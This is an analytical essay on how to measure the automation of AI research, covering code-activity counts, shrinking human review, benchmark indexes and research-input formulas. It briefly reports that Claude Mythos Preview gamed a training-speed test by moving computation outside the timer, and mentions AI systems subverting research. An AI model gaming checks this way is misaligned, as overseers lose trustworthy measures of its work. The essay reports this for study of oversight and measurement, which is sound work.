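The added code does not seem obviously worse. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid earlier changes stayed about the same. However, the review process changed over the same period. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that automated reviewers covered rose from about 19% to 84%.

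A merged pull request was weaker evidence that a colleague had read the code at the end of the study than at the start. Patent counts had the same weakness, since they depended on the Patent Office's activity as well as inventors' activity. The study's researchers found no sign of a sudden drop in code quality, but their measures would miss many defects and any code that becomes hard to maintain.

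Code at AI developers is also getting less human review per line. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell for all types of pull request, with or without signs of AI use. By the end of the period, 17% of pull requests contained traceable AI-written code. This figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 80%, because it counts pull requests instead of lines and misses AI use that leaves no trace.

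The company's spending on Claude Code also rose, from $42 to $856 a month per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. The cost per pull request therefore rose more than tenfold, to around $19. That is still cheap compared with an engineer's time, but a measure of value added would subtract this cost, which is left out when output is measured by counting pull requests.

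Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work through to finished software. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many developers who seemed not to use AI in the same year may have used it privately.

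| What Demirer and colleagues counted | Level after adopting AI tools (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

These figures add up separate estimates for three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work on their own. The figure for releases leaves out the last group, because those agents cannot publish a release themselves.

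People may adopt new tools when they are about to be busy anyway, so Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two tools without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, while Docker, a tool for packaging software, was associated with a lasting rise of about 23%. The agents that work alongside developers were associated with a 109% rise in commits, which is too large for the timing of adoption to explain. The effect of those agents on releases was only 20%, so timing could account for a larger share of it.

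Demirer and colleagues then looked at app stores. The number of new iPhone apps per month rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Downloads of new Android apps were also flat, and downloads of new Chrome extensions continued an earlier decline.

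Among developers who adopted Claude Code, lines of code rose almost elevenfold and releases rose 29%. Anthropic's eightfold increase is also in lines of code, the measure that grew most in this study, so it too can come with only a small rise in finished products. Anthropic's final results may not have improved by the same 29%, because its engineers and their work are very different from those of the average GitHub user.

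The app-store results are the least relevant to AI research, because a good app can fail if nobody notices it, while a training method that halves the cost of a model doesn't need an audience. The small rise in releases is more relevant. It suggests that some step between writing code and finishing a product did not speed up, and AI research also has slow steps, such as waiting for computing power. But releases are an imperfect measure of output, since a project that publishes an update every month will have 12 releases a year however much it puts into each one.

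Neither study measures research results, such as a new training method that works. They do help estimate how much faster researchers might prepare and run code for their experiments. In newer codebases, He and colleagues found a gain of about 44%, while in older ones the gain was only 12% and not statistically significant. The benefit may therefore be larger for new experimental code than for a laboratory's long-standing infrastructure. But whether the experiments produce useful results also depends on which ideas people choose to test, and pull requests contain no information about that.

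### When a count becomes a target

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It could apply at the company that He and colleagues studied, because the engineers knew which number their boss wanted to double. The easiest way to cheat would have been to split each change into several smaller ones, but the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Output also changed little at the time of the announcement. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, and most of the gain came later, as they used the tools more. Longer working time explains at most a fifth of the gain.

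He and colleagues take this as evidence against gaming, but acknowledge that none of their checks measures how much the added code accomplishes. The count still lost some of its meaning, because the company kept up with the extra pull requests partly by having people review a smaller share of them. No one had to be dishonest for this to happen, since a company that manages towards one number has less reason to protect what that number doesn't measure.

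Safety thresholds create the opposite incentive. If a faster pace of research triggers burdensome duties, as it does under Anthropic's policy, a company has a reason to report a slower pace. It may also want investors and job applicants to believe that AI is transforming its work. It can serve both aims by publishing a large multiple for code and a cautious estimate for the pace of progress. Both figures could be accurate, so an outsider could not infer bad faith from the difference.

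A company could also understate the pace without publishing a false number. It could choose a baseline that includes recent fast years, leave experimental code out of the total, or wait for another quarter of data before reaching a conclusion. A limit on the share of AI-written code would be especially easy to avoid, because a company that labels its own code could label less of it as AI-written. In He and colleagues' study, the company labelled which pull requests came from AI, and the researchers could not see how it decided.

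There is little evidence about whether AI companies do any of this. Anthropic's announcement that it had met its own threshold is some evidence against it, since the company took on additional duties as a result. But Anthropic made the announcement in a stock-market filing, and investors may well see rapid progress as good news.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, recommend tracking several measures together, because no single one captures the automation of AI research perfectly. Their proposed measures include how researchers spend their time, how companies divide their computing power, and how often AI systems subvert the research process. They also suggest that companies report some of these figures to governments in confidence, perhaps as industry-wide totals.

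Confidential reports would remove the temptation to impress investors, but a company would still have a reason to play down its progress to a regulator, so someone outside the company would need to check the figures against the original records. Measures at different levels would help, because it's harder to distort all of them consistently. If a company's code output had risen eightfold and it reported no change in the pace of progress, an auditor could ask where the extra work had gone.

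### The case for counting activity

The strongest argument for activity counts is that they are available early. A laboratory can count a week's code as soon as the week ends, but it may take months to train and test the model that the code contributes to. Anthropic's figures for lines of code per engineer were flat from 2021 to 2024, began to rise in 2025 when Claude started running code as well as suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026 as its models worked independently for longer. These increases are a useful early sign that the work has changed, but their size is a poor guide to how much the research has sped up.

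Activity counts are also easy to collect, because the software that stores a company's code already records every change, and they are hard to dispute. Two auditors with the same records and the same definition should arrive at the same number of lines, even if they disagree about what it means, whereas they could easily disagree about whether one model is twice as big an improvement as another. Griliches came to a similar view of patents. After describing their problems, he concluded that no other source came close in the quantity and detail of its data, and that economists should keep using patent data with care.

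A flat count can be more informative than a rising one. If researchers were writing no more code and running no more experiments than before, it would be hard to argue that AI labour had greatly accelerated their work, unless AI was helping them choose much better experiments. But an eightfold rise in code is compatible with a large acceleration, a small one or none.

Activity counts are most useful for the other reason to care about automated research: people may understand less and less of what happens inside the laboratory. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. Anthropic also reports that human review has become a bottleneck. If each engineer merges eight times as much code, people have to read eight times as much or leave more of it unread,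 even if the next model is no better than it would have been without the extra code.

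## Quality adjustment and the choice of scale

A developer that counts finished models instead of lines of code still has to decide how much better each model is than the last. Economists faced the same problem when measuring computer production. The number of computers sold is a poor measure of output, because each generation is much faster than the one before. List prices are also misleading, because a new computer often costs about as much as its predecessor, which makes it look as if computing has hardly become cheaper. Until the mid-1980s, the US national accounts assumed that computer prices never changed.

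### Prices of products that keep improving

Suppose a shop sells one computer a year of each model it stocks:

| Model | Speed | Price in year 1 | Price in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1 | $1,000 | – |
| Standard | 4 | $2,000 | $1,600 |
| Pro | 16 | – | $2,800 |

The average list price rises by 47%, from $1,500 to $2,200, although customers are clearly getting better value.

A matched-model index compares only the models on sale in both years. Here that leaves the Standard, so the index falls by 20%. This avoids comparing models of different quality, but it ignores the Pro in the year it arrives. If manufacturers pass on most improvements through new models and barely cut the prices of old ones, the index misses most of the progress.

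A hedonic index estimates how much buyers pay for each characteristic of a product. In year 1, a machine that was four times as fast cost twice as much. On that pattern, a machine as fast as the Pro would have cost $4,000 in year 1. The Pro costs $2,800, which is 30% less. Averaging this with the 20% fall for the Standard gives a fall of about 25%. In practice, statisticians estimate the pattern by regression, using many models and several characteristics. The $4,000 estimate is the weak point, because the fastest computer of year 1 was only a quarter as fast as the Pro, and hedonic estimates are least reliable for products that go far beyond anything sold before.

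Dividing the shop's sales by a price index gives its quality-adjusted output. Sales rose from $3,000 to $4,400, so output rose by 83% with the matched-model index and by 96% with the hedonic one. Output didn't grow if measured by the number of machines, and it quadrupled, from 5 to 20, if measured by their combined speed. The rise is much less than fourfold with the hedonic index because buyers pay only twice as much for four times the speed. So growth in output depends on how much weight the extra speed is given, even when everyone agrees on how much faster the new machines are.

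Economists use market prices to set the quality scale for computers. Prices are less useful for AI models. Anthropic, for example, chose not to put Claude Mythos Preview on general sale, and its threshold concerns what models can do rather than what customers will pay for them.

### Weighting patents

One way to give the most valuable patents more weight is to count how often later patents cite them. Hall, Jaffe and Trajtenberg (2005), in *Market Value and Patent Citations*, compared the stock-market values of US firms with the citations their patents received. Among firms with similar research spending and patent counts, those with one more citation per patent had market values about 3% higher. Citations therefore contain information about value that a simple count of patents leaves out.

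Citations take years to arrive, so a patent granted last year has few, however good it is. Researchers can correct for this by scaling up recent patents' counts. If patents typically receive a tenth of their citations in the first two years, a two-year-old patent with three citations counts as one with 30. This also multiplies any luck in the early citations by ten. Researchers can instead compare each patent only with others from the same year. This is fair to recent patents, but it gives every year's average patent the same value, so researchers can't use it to tell whether patents are getting better or worse overall.

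Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2017), in *Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth*, instead estimated the value of patents from how each firm's shares moved in the days after the Patent Office announced a grant. Suppose a firm worth $10 billion gains 0.1% more than the market, or $10 million. If investors had thought the grant 50% likely, half of the patent's value was already in the share price, so the patent is worth about $20 million. Most movements in share prices have nothing to do with patents, so the method corrects for them statistically.

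A measure based on share prices is available within days of the grant, but the grant often comes years after the invention. The method also works only for listed firms, and it measures profit, so a patent that only blocks a competitor can score highly.

AI developers face a similar delay, because the value of a new training method becomes clear only when larger models use it. Anthropic says it becomes more confident over time about the size of research contributions. A company that waits for that confidence before deciding whether it has met a safety threshold could be a model generation late.

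### One scale for many benchmarks

Developers usually measure capability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that yield a percentage score. Each benchmark covers only a few skills and a limited range of difficulty. Within a year or two of a benchmark's release, the best models often get nearly everything right, so their scores no longer distinguish them. To try to get around this, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which places many benchmarks on one scale.

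Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on three numbers:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, and D and α are the benchmark's difficulty and slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%, and the slope determines how fast scores rise around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a coding benchmark with a gentle slope, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a steep slope. Both have a difficulty of 145.4. When a model's capability goes from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models with capabilities close to its difficulty, while WeirdML is useful over a wider range.

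Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Their program searches for the combination of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduces the scores. It uses no information about when a model came out or how much computing power went into it. The same approach lets examiners compare students who sat different exams.

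New benchmarks are placed on the scale using models that have been tested on both old and new ones. Suppose an old benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2. Model X scores 73% on it and model Y scores 88%, which puts X at 145 and Y at 150. On a new benchmark, X scores 27% and Y scores 50%. Both scores fit only if the new benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2. A later model, Z, scores 73% on the new benchmark, so its capability is 155. X and Y connect the two benchmarks as the Standard connected the prices of two years. The real program estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once, but it relies on the same kind of overlap.

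The scale's unit and zero point are arbitrary. Adding ten to every capability and difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged, and so would doubling the capabilities and difficulties while halving the slopes. Epoch AI fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

### Saturation and thin links

Model Z would score about 95% on the old benchmark. If its score were two percentage points too high or too low by chance, the capability estimate from that benchmark alone would fall anywhere from 153 to 157. On the new benchmark, the same error would move the estimate by only half a point either way. Because small score errors near the top of a benchmark cause large errors in estimated capability, Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%.

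Very hard benchmarks have the opposite problem, because nearly every model scores close to zero. Ho and colleagues suspect that this leads them to overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks.

Benchmarks can also have too few models in common to be linked reliably. In the example, only X and Y connect the old benchmark to the new one. If Y had scored 45% on the new benchmark by bad luck, instead of 50%, that benchmark would seem harder, with a gentler slope, and Z's score of 73% would put it at 157.5 instead of 155. If X, Y and Z came out a year apart, that one error would make steady progress look like a 50% acceleration. With dozens of shared models, such errors would mostly cancel out, but the newest models and the hardest benchmarks always have the least overlap with earlier ones.

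The published index has this problem at the frontier. Epoch AI put GPT-5.5 Pro, from April 2026, at 161.7 and Claude Fable 5, from June, at 162.5. The 90% interval around each score is about six points wide. Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models were gaining 0.55 units a year on their original scale, or about 13 ECI points. At that rate, six points is more than five months of progress, so the index is too imprecise to show much about the pace over the seven weeks between the two models.

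Anthropic calculates its own version to compare the recent rate of improvement with an earlier one. This version covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few models and benchmarks connect the internal results to the public ones, so Anthropic warns that its scores are not comparable with Epoch's. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Claude Mythos Preview, which left its score very uncertain. Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks the greatest uncertainty, since another reasonable selection could have made the model look more or less impressive. Outsiders can't try other selections because they don't have the internal results.

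### Twice as fast on which scale?

More and better benchmarks would narrow the intervals, but they wouldn't settle what "twice as fast" means. METR's time horizon is a good example because its unit is easy to understand. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then estimates how long a task can be before a model fails half the time. Suppose the best model's horizon is 1 hour in the first year, then 2, 4 and 8 hours in the years that follow. The table puts the same four models on several scales, assuming that each doubling of the horizon is worth five index points:

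| Scale | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Yearly gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon in hours | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 1, 2, 4 |
| Doublings since year 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Capability index | 140 | 145 | 150 | 155 | 5, 5, 5 |
| Score on one benchmark | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 23, 23, 15 |

The pace of progress doubles every year when measured in hours, stays constant in doublings or index points, and eventually slows on the benchmark. A company that had promised to act when progress became twice as fast would have to act in year 3 if it counted hours, but never if it counted doublings.

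The test in Anthropic's policy is whether one year has brought two years of progress at the baseline rate, which makes the choice of scale matter less. Suppose everyone agrees that the horizon would normally reach 16 hours in year 5 and 32 hours in year 6. If it reaches 32 hours in year 5, it is a year early on any scale.

But someone has to forecast the normal path, and the forecast depends on the scale. A forecaster who thinks in doublings expects 16 hours in year 5. A forecaster who thinks in hours sees that the horizon last rose by 4 hours, so expects 12 hours in year 5 and 16 in year 6. If the horizon reaches 16 hours in year 5, the first forecaster sees an ordinary year and the second sees two years of progress in one.

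The choice of scale is therefore partly an empirical question, because some scales give better forecasts than others. In the example, the forecaster who thinks in hours would have predicted 3 hours for year 3 and 6 hours for year 4, both too low, while one who thinks in doublings would have been right every year.

Real progress has also looked steady on scales of this kind. Ho and colleagues found that the best models' capabilities rose in roughly a straight line over time, even though their method uses no dates. A model's position on their index also predicted the logarithm of its time horizon fairly well (R² = 0.85), so each extra point multiplies the horizon by about the same factor. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, five points corresponded to about one doubling of the horizon when the index launched. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* now lists METR's time horizons among the index's components,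 so some of the future agreement between the two measures will be automatic.

A scale that has worked in the past can still fail. Extending the straight line in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the next year's progress, probably because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. When a forecast fails, the trend may have changed, or the scale may have been a poor one all along. It usually takes several more models to find out which.

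### Scales with a natural unit

Changing the unit or zero point of the capability index doesn't change the ratio between two rates of progress, just as a place warming twice as fast as another in Celsius is also warming twice as fast in Fahrenheit. But an exponential index would fit the data equally well. If every capability C and difficulty D were replaced with e^C and e^D, and the equation were changed to match, it would predict exactly the same scores. Cunningham and colleagues use this exponential version in their model of AI progress. On their scale, the steady gain of 13 points a year becomes a more than 400,000-fold increase in capability every year.

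They point out that the choice of scale does not affect the product of elasticities that determines whether acceleration sustains itself. If a different scale makes capabilities respond more strongly to algorithmic efficiency, it also makes research respond less strongly to capabilities, and the two effects cancel. So people who measure capabilities on different scales can still agree on whether algorithmic efficiency would keep accelerating.

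Algorithmic efficiency doesn't have this ambiguity, because halving the computation needed for an equally capable model is a twofold gain however capability is scored. The dollar cost of a fixed capability also has a natural unit, but it falls when chips get cheaper as well as when algorithms improve.

Both measures are matched-model indexes, since they follow the same capability over time. Like other such indexes, they work only for a capability that developers could already produce in the earlier year. Nobody could have trained a model as good as GPT-5 in 2019 at any realistic price, so there is no earlier cost to compare. The result also depends on which capability is chosen. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the efficiency of initial training has improved by a factor of 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 for frontier models. Estimates that cover the whole of training range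 from 3.5 to 10 a year.

Expressing progress in a natural unit, such as computing power saved, makes a measure easier to interpret but not necessarily more precise. Ho and colleagues tried to convert progress on their index into this unit. They needed to know how much capability rises when a developer uses more computation and changes nothing else, so they looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family, the models used the same algorithms and data but differed in size. Averaging the three, they estimated that efficiency improves sixfold a year. But the estimates for the individual families were 4, 5 and 20, and the ranges around them ran from 1 to 50.

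The conversion greatly affects estimates of how much computing power a year of progress is worth. With the average from the Llama families, 13 index points correspond to about 26 times as much computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate a steeper relationship between computation and capability, which gives about 7.5 times. They compared models across all of Epoch's data, where models trained with more computation also tend to be newer and have better algorithms, so their estimate of the effect of computation probably includes some of the effect of better algorithms.

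This disagreement matters much less for deciding whether the pace has doubled. If each tenfold increase in computation adds the same number of index points, then doubling the points gained per year means squaring the yearly multiple, whether that multiple is 7.5 or 26. Anthropic's policy illustration follows the same rule, under which horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours do not count as acceleration because each is twice the one before.

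A workable threshold therefore has to specify the scale and whether it counts amounts or multiples. It also needs a baseline, written down before anyone knows the results, that gives the level capabilities would reach in each future year at the normal pace. If the scale is an index, the developer has to fix the list of benchmarks too. Epoch AI refits its whole index when new data arrive. This is good statistical practice, but it can slightly shift the scores of old models and so move a company's baseline.

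The period of measurement matters as well. Suppose two models come out half a year apart, and each has a margin of error of three points either way. At the normal pace the newer one should be 6.5 points ahead, but if the errors are independent, the measured lead could easily be anywhere from about 2 to 11 points. Over a full year, the same errors would be half as large in proportion to the expected gain. (Models that share benchmarks also share some of their errors, so the true ranges may be narrower.)

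### What an index leaves out

An index measures only what its benchmarks test. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that theirs probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and that benchmarks are often unrealistic and cover only part of what is economically useful. Their index does not measure speed or price, so a model that did the same work at a tenth of the cost would get the same score, even though it could let a laboratory do much more research.

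The weighting is also partly accidental. If Epoch split one benchmark into two similar halves, the index would give that material twice as much weight. Statisticians weight the products in a price index by how much people spend on them, but nobody knows the right weights for skills.

A single number also hides differences between models. Claude models did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, and worse on a test of recognising places from photographs. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Models differ more from people than from each other. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, which proposes replacing the single scale with four, notes that most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles and little better than chance on graduate-level science questions. Many models do the opposite, so no single ranking of tests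 by difficulty can fit both groups.

Some of the most important abilities that benchmarks omit are hard to test at all. On every one of Anthropic's automated research tasks, Claude Mythos Preview reached the level that Anthropic considers equivalent to at least eight hours of skilled work. But when Anthropic asked 18 of its staff about the model's weaknesses, they mentioned managing ambiguous week-long tasks, understanding the organisation's priorities, research taste and checking its own work. The sample is small, but the answers fit the way benchmarks work. A benchmark needs clear instructions and a reliable way to mark the answers, which excludes much of what a senior researcher does.

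Cunningham and colleagues build this distinction into their model, where narrow capabilities are those that help improve algorithms and broad capabilities are those that raise economic output. Only the narrow ones are necessary for the feedback loop, so AI could keep getting better at optimising AI systems while its usefulness elsewhere grew at the old pace. In practice, narrow capabilities would probably cover many tasks whose results are easy to check, such as programming and much of mathematics. Cunningham and colleagues also think that narrow progress could spill over into broad capabilities, for instance if a system optimising for benchmarks discovered a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

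During such a narrow acceleration, a general index could be wrong in either direction. Most benchmarks consist of easily checked tasks, so the index might rise rapidly and make models seem to be improving at everything. But if the gains were confined to a few skills that matter for AI research, the other benchmarks would dilute them. Separate indexes would help distinguish these cases, and Epoch AI's *Overview* mentions existing versions for software engineering and mathematics.

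The kind of measure a threshold needs depends on its purpose. A developer should measure narrow research skills to detect the feedback loop early, and abilities in another field to judge how soon AI might become dangerous there.

Easily checked tasks are also easier to cheat on. In the test of speeding up training code, Claude Mythos Preview moved the computation to a part of the program that the timer didn't cover, so the timed part only had to look up the answer. Anthropic checked for such tricks and excluded the affected runs, but any cheat it missed would be counted as progress.

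### Detecting a change with an imperfect index

An index that covers only part of what AI can do may be good enough to detect a change in the pace of progress, as long as its errors stay roughly the same. Similarly, a bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high still measures weight loss correctly.

There is some evidence that this works. Ho and colleagues found a break in the trend in April 2024. The best models gained 0.35 units a year before it and 0.69 a year afterwards, 1.95 times as fast. METR, using different tests, found that the time horizon went from doubling every seven months to every four, 1.75 times as fast. The agreement between the two measures makes it less likely that the change came from a flaw in one of them. But both give a lot of weight to easily checked problems, where reasoning models improved most, so the agreement is weaker evidence that AI progress sped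 up more broadly.

Ho and colleagues also tested the method on simulated data, where they knew the true pace. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling within two to three months if all models sped up. But when the pace had not changed, it still gave a positive result 38% of the time on average. If there were a 20% chance beforehand that the pace had doubled, and the method never missed a real doubling, a positive result would raise that chance to only about 40%. Ho and colleagues recommend treating such a result as a reason to investigate further. The simulations also assumed that the pace changes all at once. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a shorter article about the paper, notes that real accelerations may be more gradual.

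The assumption that errors stay the same is most doubtful when developers change how they train their models. If a company starts working harder on the skills that benchmarks test, its scores will rise faster than its models' general usefulness, and the index will show an acceleration. Epoch AI runs some tests itself and collects results from independent leaderboards, which reduces the bias from companies that publish only their best scores, but companies can still train for the tests. Testers can check for this by giving old and new models tasks that nobody outside the testing organisation has seen. If the newer models' lead is much smaller on those tasks than on the public ones, some of the apparent acceleration probably came from training for the benchmarks.

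## Research inputs when some of the researchers are machines

A laboratory that has measured its pace of progress also needs to measure its effort to calculate its research productivity. Effort is harder to measure for AI than it was for crops or computer chips, because an AI laboratory buys people's time, computing power for experiments, and the work of AI models. These inputs are very different, so adding them up requires a common unit.

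### From spending to researchers

Economists usually measure research input by dividing a firm's research spending by a wage, as Bloom and colleagues did for chips. If a firm spends $100 million a year on research and a highly educated worker earns $100,000, the firm has 1,000 effective researchers, even if it employs only 600 people and spends the rest of the money on equipment. The calculation converts equipment into the number of researchers the same money would have hired. It also gives more weight to more productive people, as long as they earn more.

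The method works if equipment prices rise at about the same rate as wages, or if equipment is a small part of the budget. Neither is true of an AI laboratory. Wages rise while computation gets cheaper, and Anthropic's research spending is mostly computation, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware).

Suppose a laboratory spends 30% of its research budget on people and 70% on computation. In one year its spending doubles, wages rise by 10% and computation becomes 30% cheaper. Dividing the growth in spending by the growth in wages gives 2/1.1, so research input seems to have grown 1.8-fold. But the laboratory's mix of inputs became about 20% cheaper (1.1^0.3 × 0.7^0.7 = 0.80), so research input actually grew 2.5-fold (2/0.80). If this happened three years in a row, the wage method would understate the growth in research input, and therefore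 overstate research productivity, by a factor of 2.6.

Salary changes can also distort measures of research input. If laboratories bid against each other for the same people until pay doubles, dividing spending on researchers by the average graduate wage doubles the measured input, even though the researchers are no more able. Dividing by the laboratory's own average salary avoids this, but then a laboratory that replaced its staff with much better people at twice the pay would show no increase in input.

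Some real spending figures became available on October 26, 2026, when Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company has to publish before selling shares to the public. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and internal use, about five times the $1.20 billion of a year earlier. If computation had become 30% cheaper over the year (an invented figure), Anthropic would have used about seven times as much of it for these purposes.

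### A formula for combined input

Cunningham and colleagues propose a measure that avoids converting everything into researchers:

growth of R = S_L × g_L + S_E × g_E + S_K × g_K

R is research input. L is human researchers, E is experimental compute, and K is AI labour, which they measure by the computing power used to run models for research. Each g is an input's growth rate, and each S is its share of research spending. Subtracting the growth in input prices from the growth in total spending gives the same answer, but they note that no ready-made price index suits AI research.

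Spending shares are the right weights if the laboratory minimises its costs. Suppose it spends $30 million on people, $60 million on experimental compute and $10 million on AI labour. If an extra dollar of compute bought more research than an extra dollar of salary, the laboratory could get the same research for less by moving money from salaries to compute. It would keep doing so until the last dollar bought the same amount of research everywhere. At that point, 1% more staff costs $0.3 million and 1% more experimental compute costs $0.6 million, so the compute adds twice as much research. Since 1% more of every input means 1% more R by definition, the elasticities of R are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the same as the spending shares. (Any duplication of effort comes in later, through λ.)

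Real laboratories cannot always adjust like this. Anthropic told investors that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", and it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. A laboratory that can't get as many chips as it wants would gain more from another dollar of compute than from another dollar of salary, so compute's share of spending understates its importance. Cunningham and colleagues reply that the shares still reflect what the firm believes each input is worth.

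The following example is illustrative. The growth rates in the formula are continuous, so the yearly multiples have to be raised to the power of their shares and multiplied together:

| Input | Share of spending | Growth in a year | Effect on research input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 30% | 2x | 2^0.3 = 1.23 |
| Experimental compute | 60% | 3x | 3^0.6 = 1.93 |
| AI labour | 10% | 100x | 100^0.1 = 1.58 |
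| All three | 100% | – | 3.8x |

Without the growth in AI labour, research input would have risen 2.4-fold. A hundredfold increase in AI labour raises that total by only 58%, because AI labour is a small part of the budget.

The share for researchers is at least plausible, since one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite puts salaries at about a third of the cost of developing a model. They found no data on spending on AI labour. Their calibration assumes that research input triples each year, in line with staff and computing power, which leaves out the recent surge in AI labour. They justify this partly on the grounds that their figure for algorithmic progress dates from 2024, before coding agents became common, so it would be a mistake to divide it by the research input of 2026.

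### When one input grows a hundredfold

The hundredfold growth in the example comes from a real figure, although that figure describes a share of computing power rather than a quantity. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), a product announcement from July, reported that the share of the company's research compute used for internal coding inference (running models that write code for its own staff) had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI didn't give the starting or final share, but the starting share must have been 1% or less, because a share can't exceed 100%.

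Keeping the spending shares fixed is unrealistic when growth is this fast. In the example, doubling the number of researchers at the same wage raises their cost to $60 million. If that is still 30% of the budget, the whole budget is $200 million and AI labour gets $20 million. The laboratory is then getting a hundred times as much AI labour for twice the money, so the price of AI labour must have fallen by a factor of 50. If prices had stayed the same, the laboratory would be spending $1 billion on AI labour, about 80% of its budget.

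Which share to use makes a large difference. Suppose AI labour grows 100-fold over six months and its share of spending rises steadily from 0.2% to 20%. The table shows the effect on total research input, leaving the other inputs aside:

| Share used in the formula | Effect of AI labour on research input |
|---|---|
| Starting share, 0.2% | 1.01x |
| Final share, 20% | 2.51x |
| Average of the two | 1.59x |
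| Recalculated every month | 1.23x |

The monthly calculation is the most accurate. Most of the hundredfold growth happened while AI labour was a tiny part of research, when even doubling it made little difference. A laboratory therefore needs frequent spending data to measure its research input, and a comparison of two dates half a year apart can be badly wrong.

The estimate also depends on the unit used to measure AI use. OpenAI's internal use of agents, measured in tokens (small pieces of text a model reads and writes), grew about 22-fold over the same six months. The figures may cover different teams, and larger models use more computation for each token. Using 22 instead of 100 in the original example would lower the growth in research input from 3.8x to 3.2x. OpenAI warned that these adoption figures "do not measure research progress on their own".

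### Three ratios from the same year

Suppose the illustrative laboratory's pace of progress doubles in the year when its headcount doubles and its total research input grows 3.8-fold. There are at least three ways to describe what happened:

| Measure | Change over the year |
|---|---|
| Progress per calendar year | 2x |
| Progress per person | No change |
| Progress per unit of research input | 0.53x |

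All three are correct, and a company could report whichever suited it. For example, it could tell investors that progress had doubled and tell a regulator that its researchers were no more productive than before.

A safety threshold should use progress per calendar year, because that determines how long everyone else has to react, for example by passing laws or repairing vulnerable computer systems. This is true however many people or chips the laboratory used. Chan and colleagues point out that understanding and responding to a new technology already takes years, and may not get faster when AI research does.

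This measure could penalise a laboratory for growing, because a company that bought four times as many computers could reach the threshold with little help from AI. Anthropic's policy deals with this by requiring a plausible link to automation. That is better than dividing progress by research input, which could hide a real acceleration whenever spending rose faster than progress.

Progress per person is more useful for judging oversight. If a laboratory halves its staff and keeps the same pace, the calendar measure stays the same, but progress per person doubles and each remaining researcher has twice as much to follow. Progress per person can also rise because the laboratory bought more computers, however, so it is a poor measure of AI's contribution.

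Progress per unit of research input helps forecast whether a faster pace will last. Bloom and colleagues found that this ratio was falling in most industries. In the example, the laboratory needed almost four times the input to double its pace, which suggests that the pace would slow if its budget stopped growing.

Progress per unit of research input is also easy to misread once AI labour counts as an input. If AI does more of the research, input rises, so the ratio can fall even when the AI's work is very useful. In the example, the ratio falls to 0.53 with AI labour included in the total. Without it, input grows 2.4x and the ratio falls only to 0.84. The difference comes entirely from whether AI counts as one of the researchers or as a reason the human researchers get more done. Either definition is reasonable, but a company has to state which one it uses and keep to it.

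### OpenAI's account of its own research

The most detailed public figures on AI labour come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6. OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

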